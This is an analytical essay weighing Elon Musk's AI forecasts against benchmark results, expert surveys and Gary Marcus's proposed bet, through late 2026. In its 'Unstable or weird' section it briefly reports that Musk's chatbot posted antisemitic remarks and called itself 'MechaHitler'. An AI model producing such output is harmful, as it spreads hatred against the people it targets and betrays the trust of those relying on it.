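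GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and 9 points for general knowledge. It scored 7 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, 4 for vision and 6 for hearing, all areas where GPT-4 scored zero. Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning and retain what they learn.

The scale is a little unfair to Musk because it stops at the level of an educated adult, so a model that is far better than people at mathematics still gets only 10 points for it. Others could also dispute giving the ten abilities equal weight. But extra points for mathematics would not fix a memory that scores zero. GPT-5, which came out slightly after the deadline, had not reached the level of an educated adult in all ten abilities, so it was not vastly smarter than humans.

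### Whether speed, breadth and contest wins are enough

A defender of Musk could reply that "smarter" doesn't mean better at everything. Einstein was smarter than most people but may have been worse than many at remembering appointments. By July 2025, AI was ahead of people in several ways normally associated with intelligence. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

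Their breadth was even more striking. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions across more than 100 disciplines, written by nearly 1,000 experts, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. xAI's staff said at the launch that Grok 4 had answered about a quarter of them without tools. Musk guessed that the best any single person could do was perhaps 5%. Although that was only a guess, he was probably right that no one could come close to Grok 4's score, because nobody is an expert in a hundred disciplines.

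Musk's forecast of AI vastly smarter than humans did not hold, though a forecast that AI would know more than any person and beat most people in written exams would have. He was talking about people who could not imagine a computer as smart as themselves, and in July 2025 those people were still better than any machine at much of their own work. A scientist, for example, has to choose a question worth asking, notice when an experiment has gone wrong and remember months later what failed. These abilities depend on one another, and great strength in one does not make up for the absence of another. AI's uneven ability matters here because its failures were in central parts of intellectual work, rather than in peripheral matters like Einstein's appointments.

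Grok 4, whose knowledge Musk placed above PhD level in every subject, had some surprisingly basic gaps. It scored 15.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that ordinary people can solve, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*.

Judgement remained a weakness of AI after the deadline. In November 2026, when AI was already proving famous open theorems, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met its standard for an employee. The models of July 2025 were much weaker, so they would certainly have fallen short too.

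The forecast therefore missed by a wide margin. Musk deserves credit for the direction and much of the pace, and anyone who heard him in 2020 and concluded that little would happen by 2025 made a worse mistake than he did. The time horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, the leading language model of 2019, to nearly two hours for o3, an increase of more than three thousand times in about six years. Progress was also speeding up as the deadline approached. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and about every 210 over the longer run.

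### "Unstable or weird"

Musk's milder forecast, that things would get "unstable or weird", is harder to judge because he gave no measure of either, and either one would make the forecast correct. He also said that everything would not necessarily go to hell, which isn't a prediction because it doesn't rule out disaster.

Weird events are easy to find in July 2025. The day before the Grok 4 launch, Musk's chatbot posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". But the world was already far from normal when he made the forecast. Dowd interviewed him during a pandemic, a week after bitcoin scammers had taken over the Twitter accounts of Musk, Joe Biden and Barack Obama. It is therefore difficult to imagine a July 2025 so ordinary that he would have had to admit he was wrong.

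Musk also presented the weirdness he predicted as a result of AI becoming vastly smarter than people. That had not happened by 2025, so whatever was strange about that year had other causes, including much more limited AI. The prediction of weirdness is too vague to score, and it does not make up for the part of the forecast that failed.

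## The forecasts still open: 2030 to 2040, and AGI by 2029

Two of Musk's dated forecasts can still come true. He made the first in June 2017, after New Scientist tweeted that experts expected AI to be able to beat people at everything by 2060. Musk thought 2030 to 2040 was more likely and wrote that "2060 would be a linear extrapolation, but progress is exponential". According to International Business Times' *Will Robots Take Your Job?*, he said in a follow-up tweet that he hoped he was wrong.

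### The survey behind the headline

The experts were machine learning researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, report that 352 of them answered a survey in the spring of 2016, about a fifth of those contacted. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within nine years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061, but the headline gave the date without the probability.

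The survey estimate that Musk disagreed with varied widely depending on who was asked, and even more depending on how the question was worded. The combined date was 30 years away for researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia and 74 years away for those who had taken it in North America. When the team asked a smaller group about the automation of all jobs, instead of all tasks, the date moved to 122 years away. In *Some survey results!* (Grace, 2017), the survey's lead author pointed out that this is the wrong way round, because logically the jobs should be automated first.

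### Why exponential progress does not give a date

Musk was wrong about how the researchers had arrived at 2060. They had estimated probabilities rather than drawn a straight line, and 67% of them thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues did calculate a straight-line estimate in a later edition of the survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, based on how far researchers thought their own area had come towards human level. The median was 19 years, compared with 24 years when the team asked researchers directly about HLMI.

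His argument also leaves out how far AI has to go. Suppose that some measure of AI doubles every year. If HLMI requires 1,000 times the 2017 level, it arrives after ten doublings, in 2027. If it requires a million times that level, it arrives in 2037, and if it requires nine trillion times, it arrives in 2060, the date that Musk called linear. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(H/A), where A is the present level and H is the level HLMI requires. Nobody knew how large a multiple HLMI required, but with yearly doubling, Musk's range of 2030 to 2040 amounts to a claim that it was between about 8,000 and 8 million times the 2017 level.

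In AI, it is often an input, such as computing power, that grows exponentially, and ability may grow more slowly. If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount of ability, exponential growth in computing power produces only linear growth in ability. Ability can also improve suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once people prompted them to work step by step, rather than gradually as the models grew.

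Musk was right that some AI abilities would grow exponentially. METR's time horizon has done so since 2019, but nobody knows how long a time horizon would amount to HLMI.

### How the experts' dates have moved

Researchers have repeated the survey several times. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 version with a slightly looser milestone, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked an expert panel a related question in spring 2026.

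| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | Date with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 researchers | HLMI | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 researchers | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 researchers | HLMI | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 researchers | HLMI | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AGI for non-physical work | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

The date barely changed for six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the year after ChatGPT's release. Half of the 2023 respondents had to give the year by which HLMI would reach a given probability, and their answers put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, the last year of Musk's range. The other half had to give the probability of HLMI by set years, and their answers put a 50% chance 34 years away.

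The 2026 panel was more cautious. Its milestone was AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such AI existed, and a 25% chance that, if they did, it would be by 2039. Together, these imply about a 20% chance by 2039. However, the panel answered before AI's mathematical results of autumn 2026, which few forecasters had expected.

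### Mathematics came early, laundry late

The 2016 survey also covered 32 narrower milestones. Researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for North American undergraduates, by about 2050, and of routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals by about 2059. Some researchers estimated the chance of reaching each milestone within ten years, and their median answer was 5% for both, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016).

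AI reached the Putnam milestone within those ten years. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, on which the best student had scored 90. The milestone for theorems is harder to judge, because it requires AI to devise the theorems as well as prove them. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). People had posed those problems, but the proofs came more than thirty years before the date the survey had forecast.

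Researchers were still too cautious in December 2024, when the median forecast in a survey of more than 1,000 of them was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, as Todd (2026) notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Yet another misguided prediction about AI* (2017), a sceptical reply to Musk's tweet, had listed understanding mathematics among the things that computers of the present kind would never do. AI now clearly produces proofs, though whether it understands them is still debatable.

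Automation of physical work has progressed more slowly than researchers expected. In 2016 they gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee, and in 2023 they still expected this to happen in the future. HLMI has to do every task, so its arrival depends on the kind of work that is slowest to automate. Whether Musk's 2030 to 2040 forecast comes true now depends more on progress in robotics than in mathematics. With fourteen years left until the end of 2040, the forecast looks much more plausible than it did in 2017.

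### AGI by 2029

Musk made his other open forecast on 30 May 2022, during an argument on Twitter about whether AGI was near. "2029 feels like a pivotal year," he told Jack Dorsey, adding that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by then.

Musk gave no reasons for his forecast. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had already predicted in 1999 that machines would match any person by 2029. Kurzweil later recalled that several hundred people came to a Stanford conference on the prediction and that they expected it to take 100 years, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Elon Musk predicts AI will likely be smarter than 'all humans combined'*. Like Musk, Kurzweil thought people underestimated exponential growth. Musk may have taken the date from him, but the tweet doesn't show that he did.

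The Next Web called this possibly Musk's "most ridiculous prediction yet" and doubted that any serious person in the field, apart from investors, would agree with it. That was too strong even then, since the researchers who answered the survey that summer gave HLMI, a more demanding milestone, a 10% chance by 2029.

Musk did not keep to 2029. In March 2024 he replied to Kurzweil that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year, and smarter than all humans combined by 2029. The following month, while xAI was seeking billions from investors, he guessed that AI would surpass any one human around the end of 2025 and everyone within five years, as Morris (2024) reported in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*. At Davos in January 2026 he said that AI could be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and smarter than all of humanity within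 five years, according to Air Mail. In July 2026 he again said that AI may surpass the sum of human intelligence in five years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. At Stanford he had suggested that predicted dates should come closer if AI is speeding up, but since 2024 he has continued to predict that AI will surpass all humans combined in about five years.

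### Marcus's five objections

The day after the 2029 tweet, Marcus replied with an open letter that began with Musk's repeated promises that self-driving cars were about two years away. Morris later added that Musk had planned to fly to Mars by 2024 and that Tesla's Cybertruck arrived more than two years late. This record is a good reason to expect Musk's dates to be too early, but not to expect that what he forecasts will never happen, since the Cybertruck did arrive.

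Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with results, which gives a more direct idea of how much to discount such forecasts. He found that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. If Musk's forecast slipped in the same proportion, AGI would come between 2029 and about 2045. This estimate is rough, because a rule for six-month forecasts may not work for one of more than seven years.

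Marcus's second objection was that AI systems handle rare situations badly. They learn from examples, and most examples are of everyday events, so a system can seem almost finished and still fail whenever something unexpected happens. A few weeks earlier, a Tesla summoned remotely by its owner had crashed into a $3 million jet at a mostly empty airport. Musk had made a similar point in 2020, when he told investors how much work each further gain in reliability would take.

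Marcus also argued that intelligence consists of many abilities, and that deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, was good at only some of them. He saw no trustworthy solution for language, reasoning or common sense, and thought seven years might be too short to invent the missing tools and put them to use. This objection looks much weaker now, because four years later systems that rely on deep learning were solving open problems in mathematics.

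His fourth objection, that nobody has a good method for engineering such complex systems, has held up better. Developers still cannot trace a model's mistake to a faulty line of code the way they can in an ordinary program, and fixing one problem can create another.

Finally, he complained that AGI was too vague a term to bet on. He proposed defining it as any system that can adapt to many kinds of problems and is at least as resourceful and reliable as a person. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind who helped popularise the term, said he was happy with that definition.

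### The bet Musk ignored

Marcus offered to bet Musk $100,000. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer and academic, matched the sum, and others raised the total to $500,000 within days. Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, offered to host the bet beside an older one between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Marcus had set five tasks with the computer scientist Ernest Davis:

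1. Watch a film and say accurately what is going on, including the characters' conflicts and motivations.
2. Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it that go beyond the literal text.
3. Work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.
4. Reliably write bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines from a description in ordinary language or by talking with a non-expert, without merely joining existing libraries together.
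5. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a symbolic form that a computer can check.

Musk would win if AI could do at least three of these in 2029, and otherwise Marcus would win. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system had to do all three. The addition fits his original argument that AGI must be general, although he made it after two years of rapid progress.

A week after the offer, Musk had not replied. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his pronouncements were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches". His silence is weak evidence that he doubted his forecast, because the money meant almost nothing to him and accepting would have given his critics publicity.

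### Where the five tasks stand in late 2026

AI can probably do the film task or is close to it. Some general models have accepted long videos since 2024, but tests of video understanding often use multiple-choice questions, which are easier than explaining why a character acts the way she does. Vision was one of GPT-5's weaker areas in 2025, though models have improved considerably since.

Novels suit language models better, because GPT-5 was already good at reading and the leading models can take in a whole book at once. A fair test would use a new novel, since a model may have been trained on reviews of a famous one. This task is probably done, though there is some room to argue about "reliably".

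Cooking is the furthest off. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens in homes that were not in its training data, but tidying is much easier than preparing a meal with unfamiliar equipment. There is no good evidence that any robot could work as a cook in a stranger's kitchen. In 2022 Marcus told The Next Web that he did not see truly general-purpose humanoid robots arriving this decade, and he may well be right.

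The programming task is hard mainly because it requires an AI to write "bug-free" code "reliably". In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. A person usually needs weeks to write 10,000 lines of original code. AI agents have since become able to finish many tasks that take a day or more, but that is still short of reliably writing large programs without a bug, which few human programmers could do either.

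The last task is the one that AI has most clearly achieved. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher. Axiom Math went further in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026). Its staff directed dozens of agents in formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages, in 24 days. The agents could not translate line by line because they had to deal with errors in the published arguments. The task's requirement of "arbitrary proofs" is demanding, but few proofs in the literature are harder than these two.

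AI has therefore probably done two of the tasks, and the film task would be the third. Musk would now be the favourite to win the bet he ignored, even with the single-system rule, because some general models handle text, code and video. But winning would not prove that AGI had arrived, because the film, novel and proof tasks all involve understanding finished material, and a system could do well at them without being as resourceful or reliable as a person.

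Marcus has been slow to accept how fast AI is improving at mathematics. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast the recent progress in July 2025, and Todd reports that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

### The chance of AGI by the end of 2029

Some forecasters now expect AI to pass Musk's milestone well before his deadline. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

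Their main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, and METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If better AI speeds up the work of improving AI, progress could compound. But METR would not be surprised by a true figure anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace, and the forecasters have changed their minds quickly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that AI was advancing at only about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario. Others have also moved their forecasts earlier since METR's estimate. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

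Accuracy over a single year does not show who is right about AGI. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, the median respondent expected AI to be better than people at every cognitive task by 2030, and the group's forecasts of test scores were about right, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that respondents who expected AI to reach that level after 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it sooner.

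Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give the best reason for doubt in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A computer can check a proof, but not whether a business plan is wise or a research question is worth asking. They also argue that organisations will adopt AI slowly, but that matters less here because Musk forecast when AGI would exist, not when it would change the economy.

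The same divide may explain why people disagree so much about how much of their own work AI will be able to do. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that more than half of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. Much of the work at an AI company is programming, whose results are relatively easy to test, so both groups could be right about their own jobs.

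With three years left, AI seems to have roughly even odds of matching people across the work they do at a computer by 2029. It is improving fastest at programming and mathematics, which are also the skills most useful for building better AI, but its judgement on open-ended work still lags. Musk did not say in the tweet whether physical work counted. If AGI must also cook, repair a pipe or care for a patient, 2029 is probably too early.
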